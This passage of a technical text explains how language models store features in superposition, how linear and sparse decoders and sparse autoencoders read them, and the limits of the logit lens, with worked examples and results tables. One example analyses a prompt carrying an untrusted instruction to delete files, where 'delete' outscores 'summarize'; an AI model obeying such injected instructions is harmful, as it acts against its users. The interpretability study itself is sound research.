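Such overlaps can be useful. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats interference as noise that a nonlinear function must remove, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, a network can arrange them so that interference reinforces the signal. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. Suppose the cosine between them is 0.6 and each feature has strength 1 when present. In a text about Christmas in December, reading either direction gives 1.6, which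 makes both features easier to detect. In a text about Christmas in July, reading the "December" direction gives 0.6 although the feature is absent.

False readings of this kind are harder to spot than random ones. A reader might suspect noise if an unrelated word appeared in a list of active features, but "December" next to "Christmas" looks correct.

### Why nonlinear decoders do better

An activation can still hold information that interference obscures in a reading, and how much one can recover depends on the decoder. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, $h = f_1 - f_2$, no linear decoder could reach an $R^2$ above 1/2, but a decoder that applied a ReLU to $h$ and to $-h$ did much better on rare features.

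The best linear estimate of $f_1$ is $p + h/2$, where $p$ is the probability that each feature is present. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because half of the variance of $h$ comes from each feature whatever the value of $p$. The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are present, so its score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which approaches 1 as the features become rarer. As Shi and colleagues point out, a low score for a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent from the representation.

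The figure of 1/2 is one case of a general limit. A bound in Shi and colleagues' survey implies that for $d$ uncorrelated features with equal variance in $m$ dimensions, no linear decoder can achieve an average $R^2$ above $m/d$. For the pentagon, the limit is 2/5. The best linear decoder for the pentagon uses the same five directions but multiplies every reading by 0.4, which makes false readings smaller but underestimates real features.

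In the example with 4,096 dimensions and about 100,000 features, a linear decoder can reach an $R^2$ of only about 0.04. A decoder that outputs 1 for readings above 0.65 and 0 otherwise would reach about 0.97. Only one feature in a thousand is active, so almost all the correct outputs are zero. The linear decoder outputs a little noise for each inactive feature, and the threshold removes it.

### How wide a layer has to be

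*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, which distinguished linear representation from linear access, uses a stricter criterion. A single set of linear readings must recover every feature to within a fixed error $\varepsilon$ for every combination of up to $k$ active features with strengths between −1 and 1.

A width $m$ of order $k^2 \log d$ is enough. If no two directions overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$, $k$ active features can't disturb any reading by more than $\varepsilon$. Overlaps between random directions shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so keeping them below $\varepsilon/k$ requires a width that grows with $k^2$.

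*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves a lower bound on the width of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$, which holds even if the decoder reads features along different directions from those that represent them. If a layer is too narrow, any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one disturbs the other's reading by more than $\varepsilon/k$. A counting argument then shows that at least $2k$ features disturb the same reading by this much. At least $k$ of them shift it with the same sign, so activating exactly $k$ of those produces an error above $\varepsilon$.

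In the large example above, this worst case is far from the typical one. If only the 100 features that overlap most strongly with a given direction, out of the 100,000, were active at strength 1, they would produce a false reading of about 5.3. A random set of 100 typically produces a false reading of about 0.16.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to each reading doesn't improve the growth rate. These functions never reverse the order of two readings, so if an absent feature can read higher than a present one, it will still read higher or at best tie. The ReLU decoder that succeeds in one dimension fails when both features are present. This hardly affects its average score if the features are rare, but a guarantee for every combination of two features does not allow even one such failure.

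Decoders that use sparse optimisation need much less width. Basis pursuit, a standard method, finds the feature strengths that reproduce the activation exactly with the smallest total absolute strength. In the pentagon with A and B active, a version restricted to non-negative strengths recovers exactly 1 for each and 0 for the rest. With A and C active it fails, because B alone at strength 0.62 produces the same activation with a smaller total.

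To rule out such failures, the directions must meet a condition called restricted isometry. Under this condition, converting any sparse list of strengths into an activation roughly preserves the list's length as a vector, so two different sparse lists can't produce the same activation. Random directions meet this condition with high probability once the width is of order $k\log(d/k)$.

| Decoder | Width needed, up to constants | What the guarantee covers |
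|---|---|---|
| Linear readings | Between $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$ and $k^2\log d$ | Every combination of $k$ features, within a fixed error |
| Linear readings along random directions | $k\log d$ is enough | Any one combination, with high probability |
| Sparse optimisation | $k\log(d/k)$ is enough | Every combination, exactly, given known directions with restricted isometry |

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) illustrate the gap with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. Their formulas give about 920 dimensions for sparse optimisation and about 20,000 for linear recovery. They note that a typical width of 4,096 lies between the two.

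These figures leave out unknown constants, so they indicate how the requirements grow, not how wide an actual layer must be. The lower bound for linear recovery also doesn't strictly apply to this example, because it requires an error tolerance above $\sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt d$, which here is 2.2, more than the entire range from −1 to 1. A version for features that are either present or absent requires only that $k$ be smaller than $\sqrt d$, which is true here.

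For ordinary text, the guarantee for a single random combination of features seems more relevant than the guarantee for every combination, since most combinations never occur. But language models also have to handle unusual combinations, and researchers often most want a reliable reading in those cases.

It is also unclear whether language models themselves use anything like sparse optimisation. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement decoders that refine their estimates step by step. If trained models do this, they could pack features more densely than linear readings can recover. Shi and colleagues report the opposing argument that a feature may be useless to the model if reading it requires an iterative solver, because a network layer can apply only a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function in one step. Its proponents did not test this argument.

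### Sparse autoencoders as learned decoders

Sparse optimisation requires a list of feature directions, which researchers don't have for a trained language model. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of candidate directions from the model's activations, together with a fast method of estimating how strongly each is active. The version that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet consists of two steps:

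$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_i z_i\, g_i.$$

For each dictionary entry, the encoder reads the activation along a direction $e_i$, adds a bias $b_i$, and applies a ReLU to get the strength $z_i$. As in the toy model, a negative bias removes small amounts of interference. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each decoder direction $g_i$ by $z_i$, summing the results, and adding a constant vector $c$. The names can be confusing because the autoencoder's *encoder* estimates feature strengths, a job this section has so far assigned to a decoder.

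Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\,\lVert g_i\rVert,$$

averaged over a large sample of activations. No one has to supply labels. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the active entries, much as basis pursuit does. Because the dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions, there are many ways to rebuild each activation, and the penalty favours those that use few entries. It includes the length of $g_i$ because training could otherwise make every $z_i$ small and every $g_i$ long, which would avoid the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

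The penalty pushes down the strengths of all entries, including those that should be active. Some later designs, known as TopK autoencoders, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest readings.

A sparse autoencoder computes its strengths in one pass, while basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every activation. The single pass makes the autoencoder practical for billions of tokens, but a linear reading with a bias and a ReLU needs near-quadratic width to handle every combination. Researchers have therefore built autoencoders that refine their estimates over several steps. One type uses matching pursuit, which finds the entry with the strongest reading, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and repeats this on what remains. The subtraction removes the interference that the entry would have caused in later readings.

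Vompa compared such autoencoders on a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, an open language model. Replacing the layer's activations with the reconstructions of a one-step TopK autoencoder raised the model's loss of 1.98 by 0.100. Using 32 steps of matching pursuit instead raised it by 0.041. Another method, which adjusts all the strengths together at each step, did no better than the one-step version after 4 steps, and after 16 it did worse, raising the loss by 0.132. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very strong entries in the language model's activations, which matching pursuit can remove first.

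Estimating feature strengths more accurately also helps only if the learned directions are right. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, an iterative solver recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true directions, but not when given the directions a sparse autoencoder had learned.

### Detecting a feature and writing it

A sparse autoencoder has two directions for each dictionary entry, $e_i$ for detecting the feature and $g_i$ for writing it into the reconstruction. They differ because, to detect the feature well, $e_i$ has to respond little to other features, while $g_i$ only has to match what the feature adds to the activation.

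Suppose a model writes "the text is about a cat" along (1, 0) and "the text is happy" along (0.6, 0.8). When both are active at strength 1, reading along (1, 0) gives 1.6 for "cat". Reading along (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly 1, because "happy" contributes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. This new direction is at right angles to the writing direction of "happy" and 37 degrees away from that of "cat". It removes the interference, but the vector has length 1.25, so it amplifies random noise by a quarter.

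*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that, in principle, a feature's writing and detecting directions can be nearly at right angles while the readings remain accurate. Its construction adds one long shared vector to every writing direction and another, nearly at right angles to the first, to every detecting direction. This also makes all the writing directions nearly parallel. The construction needs long vectors, because if all the vectors have lengths close to 1, accurate readings force each feature's two directions to nearly coincide.

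When a model has more features than dimensions, the direction used to detect one feature generally can't be at right angles to all the directions along which the model writes the others. The best compromise depends on the data, because avoiding interference from a common feature matters more than avoiding it from a rare one. A classifier trained to detect a feature makes the same kind of compromise, so its direction may differ from the one along which the model writes that feature.

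*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) demonstrates this with simulated two-dimensional activations. The concept lay along the horizontal axis, and distractors added random variation. Multiplying the horizontal coordinate by 1,000 turned the classifier's direction away from the concept's, because the classifier then needed only a tiny weight on that coordinate. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) makes the same distinction for image models and gives a formula for estimating a concept's writing direction from its strengths.

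The detecting and writing directions also differ in sparse autoencoders trained on language models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average cosine between them of about 0.8 for Gemma-2-9B, though it falls to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values for Llama-3.1-8B. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds that the two directions differ more for dictionary entries with a close neighbour. This fits the cat example, where the detecting direction had to turn away from "happy" only because the writing directions overlapped.

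Measuring a feature requires its detecting direction, while adding it to an activation requires its writing direction. This distinction helps explain why a direction that works well as a probe may work poorly for steering. The rows of $W_U$ are also detecting directions, but training shaped them to predict tokens. Ignoring the final normalisation, a feature's contribution to a token's logit is its strength in the last activation times the dot product of its writing direction and that token's row of $W_U$.

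## The logit lens and the assumptions behind it

A language model computes its logits from the last state of the residual stream, but every earlier state has the same number of dimensions. One can therefore multiply any of them by $W_U$ and see which words score highest. This is the logit lens. It takes the activation $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, applies the model's final normalisation, multiplies the result by $W_U$, and ranks the tokens by their scores:

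$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{final}}(h_\ell).$$

Softmax can turn the scores into probabilities without changing their order. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) points out that the method needs no training data and has no hyperparameters. Researchers usually show the results as a grid with a row or column for each layer and the top token in each cell. When they have many examples with known answers, they count how often the right token is among the top one, five or ten.

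Suppose the two-dimensional toy model from the first section has two layers. The first adds "the subject is plural" at strength 2, and the second adds "the sentence is about the past" at strength 1. After the first layer, the activation is (1.2, 1.6). Ignoring normalisation, the lens gives "were" and "are" a logit of 2 each, and "was" and "is" a logit of −2 each. The top two words are tied because the model has represented the number of the subject but not yet the tense. After the second layer, "were" rises to 3 and "are" falls to 1.

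### What the lens showed in GPT-2

A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post studies the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, 1,600 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so that matrix can translate both the first and the last state of the residual stream into tokens. nostalgebraist wanted to know whether applying it to the states in between would also give sensible results.

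On a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the logit lens showed either nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, such as the right part of speech, in the early layers. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually near the top of the ranking, and the later layers mostly refined the order. After "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before the model correctly predicted "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma, when the correct word was "billion".

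The current input token dropped out of the top ranks almost at once, often to a rank in the hundreds or thousands. This was puzzling because GPT-2 can copy rare words from earlier in a text. In one test, the phrase "when people say plasma" appeared twice, and the model predicted the second "plasma". The lens showed the word at that position only in the last few layers. At the first occurrence, however, the rank of "plasma" fell surprisingly little from layer to layer, which may be how the model kept the word available for copying.

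nostalgebraist warned that the activations probably contain other information that logits over tokens cannot reveal, so the lens shows only some of what is going on. A comment under the post also anticipated superposition, two years before *Toy Models of Superposition*. It suggested that GPT-2 works with a set of nearly orthogonal vectors far larger than its 1,600 dimensions.

A few months earlier, in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had applied the same basic method to BERT, a model that learns to fill in masked words. They passed the vectors from each layer through BERT's output layer and got most of the input text back. In most of the models they tested, the intermediate layers gave the right token more than 80 per cent of the time. GPT-2's intermediate layers looked like guesses about the next word, while BERT's looked like the input.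 This difference makes sense because a vocabulary projection describes an activation in terms of the model's output task, and BERT's output layer learns to reproduce a text while GPT-2's learns to continue it.

### Why intermediate layers are readable at all

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens from the additive structure of the residual stream. If $\Delta_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds, the model's actual logits are

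$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{final}}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell}\Delta_k\Big).$$

Setting the sum to zero gives the logit lens, which computes exactly what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing.

That output need not make sense. nostalgebraist imagines a network that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives. The rotations would lose no information, but applying $W_U$ to the intermediate states would produce gibberish. The post gives two reasons why real transformers tend not to rotate their states this way.

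The first reason is the residual connection, which copies the stream forward unchanged. A layer could rotate a vector $h$ into $Rh$ only by learning to add the difference, $Rh - h$, and nothing in training encourages this unless the rotation helps. The second is weight decay, a common part of training that penalises the squares of the weights. One change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 add 0.1 in total. Training therefore favours many small steps towards the answer over one large one, although this is only a rough argument.

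An experiment on GPT-2 medium supports the idea that the shared stream matters. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) used 100 factual prompts to compare the top 50 tokens for the outputs of attention heads with the top 50 for the whole attention block. Each block has an output matrix that converts its heads' results into the coordinates of the stream. They found no relationship between the two lists when they skipped this matrix, but the lists overlapped when they applied it, generally more in deeper layers.

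But a shared stream does not guarantee that the lens will work. BERT-base and BERT-large both have residual connections and layer normalisation, yet Kao and colleagues found a large gap between their accuracies, especially in early layers, and could not explain it.

### One fixed probe per token

For a model that uses RMSNorm, the lens gives token $t$ the score

$$z_t = \frac{(g \odot u_t)\cdot h_\ell}{\mathrm{rms}(h_\ell)},$$

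where $u_t$ is the token's row of $W_U$, $g$ is the learned scale of the final normalisation, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The denominator is the same for every token, so the ranking depends only on the dot products. (LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds a constant for each token.) The logit lens is thus a bank of linear probes, one per token, and it uses the same directions at every layer. In GPT-2 it takes 50,257 readings of a vector with 1,600 coordinates.

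The logit lens is a linear decoder with directions fixed in advance. It has no bias or threshold suited to removing interference at the layer being read. It also ranks some token first whatever the activation contains, so a sensible-looking top token is stronger evidence if it appears across many related prompts.

A set of readings also differs from a decomposition, which would express the activation as a sum of parts. Suppose the row for "big" is (1, 0), the row for "large" is (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (2, 0). The readings are 2 for "big" and 1.6 for "large", which suggests that both are present. But the activation is exactly twice the row for "big", so its decomposition includes only "big". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude models that uses a modified lens, ranks all the tokens to describe an activation and solves for a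 sparse sum of token directions to list the active concepts. The list from the sparse sum is typically less redundant.

Most of the information loss in a logit lens readout comes from cutting the list short. If the rows of $W_U$ span the residual stream, the full set of logits determines the activation, apart from what the normalisation removes. In the toy model, one can recover the strength of "the subject is plural" by averaging the logits of "were" and "are", which gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2. More generally, one could build any linear probe of the normalised activation from the logits. But a person who sees only the top ten words cannot do this and has to guess the property from them.

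Researchers can instead choose a property and train a probe to detect it from labelled activations at one layer. Alain and Bengio introduced the idea in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where they trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of a network and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth. Training can adapt the probe's direction to the layer and reduce interference from other features. The probe can therefore find properties that have no word and properties that the layer represents in its own coordinates.

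The logit lens can do neither, but it scans tens of thousands of candidates without anyone naming them first. It also avoids a weakness of trained probes. Shi and colleagues note that even randomly initialised networks make many properties of the input linearly readable, so a trained probe can succeed on a property that the network never learned to use. The lens uses directions that were not fitted to the property of interest, so it is harder to get a good result by accident. But when the lens fails to find information, that is weak evidence that the information is missing.

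One could combine the two by training a new probe for every token at every layer. For GPT-2, this would take about 80 million weights per layer. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding was much slower than training a map into the coordinates of the existing one, and often gave worse predictions.

### Five premises

The logit lens is correct by definition as a description of what a shortened model would output, but researchers usually want to draw a stronger conclusion from it. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets non-experts run the lens on large open models. In one of its illustrations, which uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer 20 activation at "Tower". The stronger conclusion would be that the model has a feature for France, and that this feature is active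 at layer 20 and affects what the model does next. That conclusion depends on five premises.

1. Features are directions. If the model represented places as points on a curved surface, as a map of the globe does, no single reading would measure "France". The circle of weekdays poses this problem on a smaller scale.

2. Readings of overlapping directions can be told apart. Interference from features for Paris, the French language and European landmarks could put "France" at the top even if the model had no active feature for the country. The premise fails if the ranking cannot distinguish such interference from a real France feature.

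3. Intermediate layers use the output layer's coordinates. Layer 20 might represent France along a direction that later layers convert into the row for "France". The lens would then miss the feature and list whichever tokens happened to have rows near the activation. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes failure at middle layers as well documented, and several newer lenses try to correct for it.

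4. The feature has a word. A concept whose name takes several tokens has no row of its own in $W_U$. Neither does a property such as "the subject is plural", for which the toy model's lens could only offer "were" and "are". The premise fails if a feature raises the scores of no recognisable group of words, or if the words suggest a different feature.

5. The model uses the direction that the reading names. Later layers may ignore or overwrite it. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held, a participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The lens alone cannot show whether "steward" had any effect on that answer. Testing this requires an intervention, such as activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of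 the model into another. When Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into a prompt about the Colosseum, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Something in that activation clearly mattered. But the patch replaced the whole vector, so it does not show that the direction for "France" was responsible. To test that, one would have to change the activation along that direction and leave the rest alone.

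## Vocabulary directions overlap too

The logit lens reads activations along the rows of $W_U$, which far outnumber the model's dimensions. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 50,257 rows in 768 dimensions. At most 768 of these rows can be at right angles to one another, so word directions overlap, as feature directions do. The second premise, that one can distinguish readings of overlapping directions, must therefore hold for the vocabulary too.

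The Welch–Rankin bound limits how small the largest overlap can be, and a similar bound applies to the average. A result in the survey by Shi and colleagues implies that the average squared cosine between two different rows is at least the square of the Welch–Rankin limit, or about $1/m$ for a large vocabulary. For the smallest GPT-2, this minimum is 0.0013, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.036.

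In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured the overlap in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared cosine fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$, though the data were noisy. Random directions would follow the same rule, so the trend alone is little evidence of how training arranged the rows.

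Liu and colleagues also found that no model had given any token a row of zeros. The softmax may be one reason, since a token with a zero row would have a logit of zero in every context, whereas a rare word needs a very low logit in almost every context. They conclude that language models are in strong superposition, but that conclusion treats every token as a separate feature. If "big" and "large" mostly share the same features, the number of tokens overstates the number of features.

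Overlap can even prevent a token from ever ranking first. If one token's row is the average of two other rows, its score is always the average of their scores, so it can never be higher than both. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) searched many public language and translation models for tokens that can never rank first and found them in only 13, all translation models. Most tokens can therefore rank first in a lens reading, but their rank depends on every feature that overlaps with their rows.

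### Complete logits and short lists

As noted in the previous section, keeping only the top few words of a lens reading discards most of its information. The complete list of logits still determines the normalised activation at any layer, as long as $W_U$ has full rank, meaning that every direction in the residual stream changes at least some logits.

Most of the complete list is redundant. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use the fact that the difference between two log-probabilities is a linear reading of the normalised activation $u$:

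$$\log p_t - \log p_s = (w_t - w_s)\cdot u,$$

where $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the tokens' rows. With one token as the reference, $m$ such differences give $m$ equations for the $m$ coordinates of $u$. In principle, $m+1$ log-probabilities are enough, provided the equations are independent. By their estimate, GPT-3.5 Turbo would require about 4,600 of its 100,277 log-probabilities. In practice they chose tokens at random and added 100 spare ones, because some rows are probably so close to being combinations of others that they add almost no information.

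A person who reads the ten highest scores in a model with 4,096 dimensions has only ten equations. These leave 4,086 dimensions undetermined, constrained only by the fact that no other token scores higher than the tenth. If the display shows the words without their scores, the reader knows only their order.

Experiments on recovering hidden prompts show that much of the information about a prompt lies outside the most likely next tokens. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word with a synonym in the first sentence of 100 Wikipedia texts and compared the model's later next-token distributions with and without the change. A measure of difference dominated by likely tokens could fall to zero as the text went on, while the exact probabilities still differed. They also trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from the complete next-token distribution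 of Llama 2 7B, and it recovered 27 per cent of them word for word. GPT-4, which received only the most likely tokens and a few worked examples, recovered none. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since only the reconstruction model was trained for the task.

Nazir and colleagues repeated the experiment with their shortened list, which for this model needs about 4,200 log-probabilities instead of 32,000, and recovered 27 per cent of prompts exactly. The complete distribution thus contains a lot of information about the earlier text, but to use it a reader needs the numerical scores of thousands of tokens, most of which look irrelevant.

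### Directions that barely move the logits

Full rank guarantees recovery only if the logits are exact. If they are rounded, recovery also depends on how strongly each direction affects them. A singular value decomposition measures this by finding orthogonal directions in the residual stream and giving each a singular value, which is how far a step of length 1 along that direction moves the logit vector. If the singular value is zero, moving along the direction doesn't change the logits, and if it is small, rounding can easily hide the change.

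*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies this analysis to the output matrix without running the model on any text. It treats the number of non-negligible singular values as the number of independent directions available for choosing words. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that in Llama 2, the direction with the largest singular value closely tracks token frequency. A component along that direction can therefore raise or lower the scores of common words together, whatever they mean.

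*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that the singular values of GPT-2's unembedding matrix drop almost to zero at around the 755th of 768, so about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits. Some neurons write to these directions. This lengthens the residual stream vector without directly changing the logits, and the final normalisation then shrinks the vector's other components, which makes the model less confident.

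Other models lose fewer dimensions. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, examined the unembedding matrices of ten models after folding in the scale of the final normalisation. Seven Pythia models and Llama-3.1-8B had no singular values near zero, so their complete logits preserve every dimension of the normalised activation. Two Qwen3 models had two or three such values each, so their complete logits preserve all but two or three dimensions.

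Researchers use the term "dark space" for the 5 per cent of directions with the smallest singular values. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* found that some attention heads and MLP components in Llama 2 can write mostly into this space. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) argues that the logit lens inherently misses the dark space because those directions have so little effect on the logits.

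Xu's experiments complicate this argument. Xu replaced the dark part of the final activation with its average over other documents, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. The replacement moved the logits less than the random changes did, but it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. It changed the most probable token in 25 to 48 per cent of documents, compared with 10 to 29 per cent for the random changes.

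The two measures disagree because they weight tokens differently. If $\delta_t$ is the change in a token's logit, the squared distance $D$ that the logits move (ignoring any shift common to all tokens) and the approximate change $F$ in the prediction are

$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{s<t}(\delta_s-\delta_t)^2, \qquad F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s<t}p_s\,p_t\,(\delta_s-\delta_t)^2.$$

Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50 per cent. Raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the odds to about 55 to 45. The same change to the logits of two very improbable words barely changes the prediction. The dark space contains several times its share of the difference between the two most probable tokens' rows, measured by squared length. Most of this excess is common to frequent tokens, and a smaller part is specific to the candidates in a given context.

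So the dark space has only a faint effect on scores across the whole vocabulary, but it can still change which of two plausible words ranks first. The effect is uneven, since a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Xu tested only the final activation, so it is unclear whether the ranking of words in a lens reading at a middle layer is equally sensitive.

### A feature with no word of its own

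Even the complete, exact logits may not determine which features are active. For example, a model could have a two-dimensional residual stream and three tokens, "cat", "dog" and "car", whose unembedding rows have length 1 and point at 0°, 120° and 240°. Each token has a feature with the same direction as its row. A fourth feature, "the text is about a pet", points at 60°, halfway between "cat" and "dog", and has no token.

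| Active features | Activation | Score of "cat" | Score of "dog" | Score of "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pet at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cat and dog at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cat and dog at strength 2, car at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The last three rows of the table have the same activation, so they have the same scores. Softmax gives "cat" and "dog" 45 per cent each and "car" 10 per cent. Someone reading this output would probably conclude that the cat and dog features are active, which is wrong if the cause is the pet feature. No other way of reading this activation could distinguish the cases. Later layers receive the same vector, so they can't distinguish them either unless they get more information from other positions.

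Suppose we assume that few features are active, and the list of possible features contains only the three words. The sparsest explanation with non-negative strengths is then cat and dog at strength 1. This correctly rules out the combination that includes "car", if such combinations are rare. But the method can't find the pet feature, because that feature isn't on the list.

Adding the pet direction to the list reverses the answer. One active feature is sparser than two, and its total strength is 1 rather than 2, so the method now always gives "pet", even when the cat and dog features really are active together. If the pet feature is active on its own in 1 per cent of texts, and the cat and dog features are each active in 1 per cent independently, then "pet" is about 100 times as likely as the pair. The odds could be very different if texts that mention cats also tend to mention dogs. Choosing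 the sparsest explanation therefore relies on an assumption about how often each explanation occurs, and it can't show that the list of features is right.

A large sample of activations provides more evidence. If the pet feature is real and varies in strength, many activations will lie along the line at 60°. If the cat and dog features vary independently, their combinations will spread across the whole area between 0° and 120°. But if the two always rise and fall together, their activations also lie on the line, and the sample looks the same as one produced by a single feature. Shi and colleagues note more generally that an accurate reconstruction does not identify the directions that produced the data. In the settings they review, sparse autoencoders recover the true features only under strict sparsity conditions.

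Exact coincidences like this one should be rarer in a model with thousands of dimensions. But anyone who reads only the top ten words constantly faces a weaker version of the problem, because very different activations can share the same top ten. The second premise therefore fails for a short list of words alone, and holds for complete logits only with further assumptions about the features.

### Splitting a score into shared features

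The rows of $W_U$ are also mixtures. The token "bug" has one row for both insects and software faults, while "bug", "Bug" and "bugs" have separate rows with much in common. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SRP, a method for finding the parts that make up these rows.

The method trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows instead of on activations. It first subtracts the average row $\mu$ from each row and divides the result by its length. The autoencoder then learns to rebuild each row from at most 256 entries of a dictionary, which in the main experiments has 32 times as many entries as the model has dimensions. Training penalises errors in the rows and, because a small error in a row can still cause a large error in a score, also penalises errors in the logit of the model's top token on a sample of English text. After restoring the original lengths, the row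 for token $t$ is

$$w_t = \mu + \sum_i z_{t,i}\,d_i + r_t,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of dictionary entry $i$, $z_{t,i}$ is how much of it the row contains, and $r_t$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

Now let $\tilde h$ be the vector that a lens passes to $W_U$. Taking its dot product with both sides splits the token's score:

$$\tilde h\cdot w_t = \tilde h\cdot\mu + \sum_i z_{t,i}\,(\tilde h\cdot d_i) + \tilde h\cdot r_t.$$

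Each term in the sum is one entry's contribution, which can be positive or negative. The term with $\mu$ cancels in the difference between two tokens' scores. The split is exact for any dictionary because the residual $r_t$ absorbs every error. A good dictionary leaves a small residual.

Suppose the row for "bug" contains 1 unit of an insect direction and 1 unit of a software-fault direction, while the row for "insect" contains 1.5 units of the insect direction. If $\tilde h$ has a reading of 0.5 along the insect direction and 4 along the fault direction, "bug" scores 3.75 higher than "insect", with the fault direction contributing +4 and the insect direction −0.25.

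He and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, after the words "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 logits higher than "insect". The dictionary entries contributed 20.43 in total, leaving a residual of −0.06. Among the leading entries, one connects most strongly to words such as "defect", "flaw" and "fault" in several languages, another to "crash" and "panic", and a third to "debug". After "The child watched a tiny crawling", entries for mosquitoes, bees and beetles helped put "bug" ahead of "error". The dictionary entries together accounted for 6.2 logits of the 7.7-logit gap between those two words.

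As an alternative, He and colleagues looked for the rows closest to the difference between "bug" and "insect". They found mostly spelling variants, led by "Bug" with a cosine of 0.49. Words that reveal the software sense, such as "glitch" and "flaw", ranked lower, with cosines about half as large. For "bug" and "error", the closest 30 rows were all variants or translations of the two words. The dictionary separates spelling from meaning better than a list of neighbouring words, which mostly reflects spelling.

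However, the short explanations in such examples include only some of the contributing entries. On Qwen3.5-2B, 76 entries are typically needed to account for 80 per cent of the total size of the contributions. Several similar entries can also represent the same concept. When a prompt contained an untrusted instruction to delete files, the lens scored "delete" 4 logits higher than "summarize", and three of the largest contributions came from separate entries for forms of "delete".

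SRP shows which parts of a word's row produced its score, but not which of the model's features produced the activation. In the three-token example, the pet feature and the cat–dog pair produce the same activation, so their contributions would be identical under any dictionary. The contributions are also readings along overlapping directions. Qwen3.5-2B's dictionary has 65,536 entries in 2,048 dimensions, so the earlier estimate of how noise produces false readings among many candidates is also relevant here.

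### How much of a score the features explain

To test the dictionaries, He and colleagues reconstructed differences between pairs of scores without adding the residual. They counted a difference as covered if the reconstruction had the correct sign and its error was less than half the true difference. They compared the dictionaries with six simpler methods, such as fitting each row from its nearest neighbours or grouping similar rows into clusters.

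| Model | Covered by SRP | Covered by the best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 75.4% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 78.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.2% | 63.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 77.7% | 64.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.6% | 57.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 75.1% | 62.4% |

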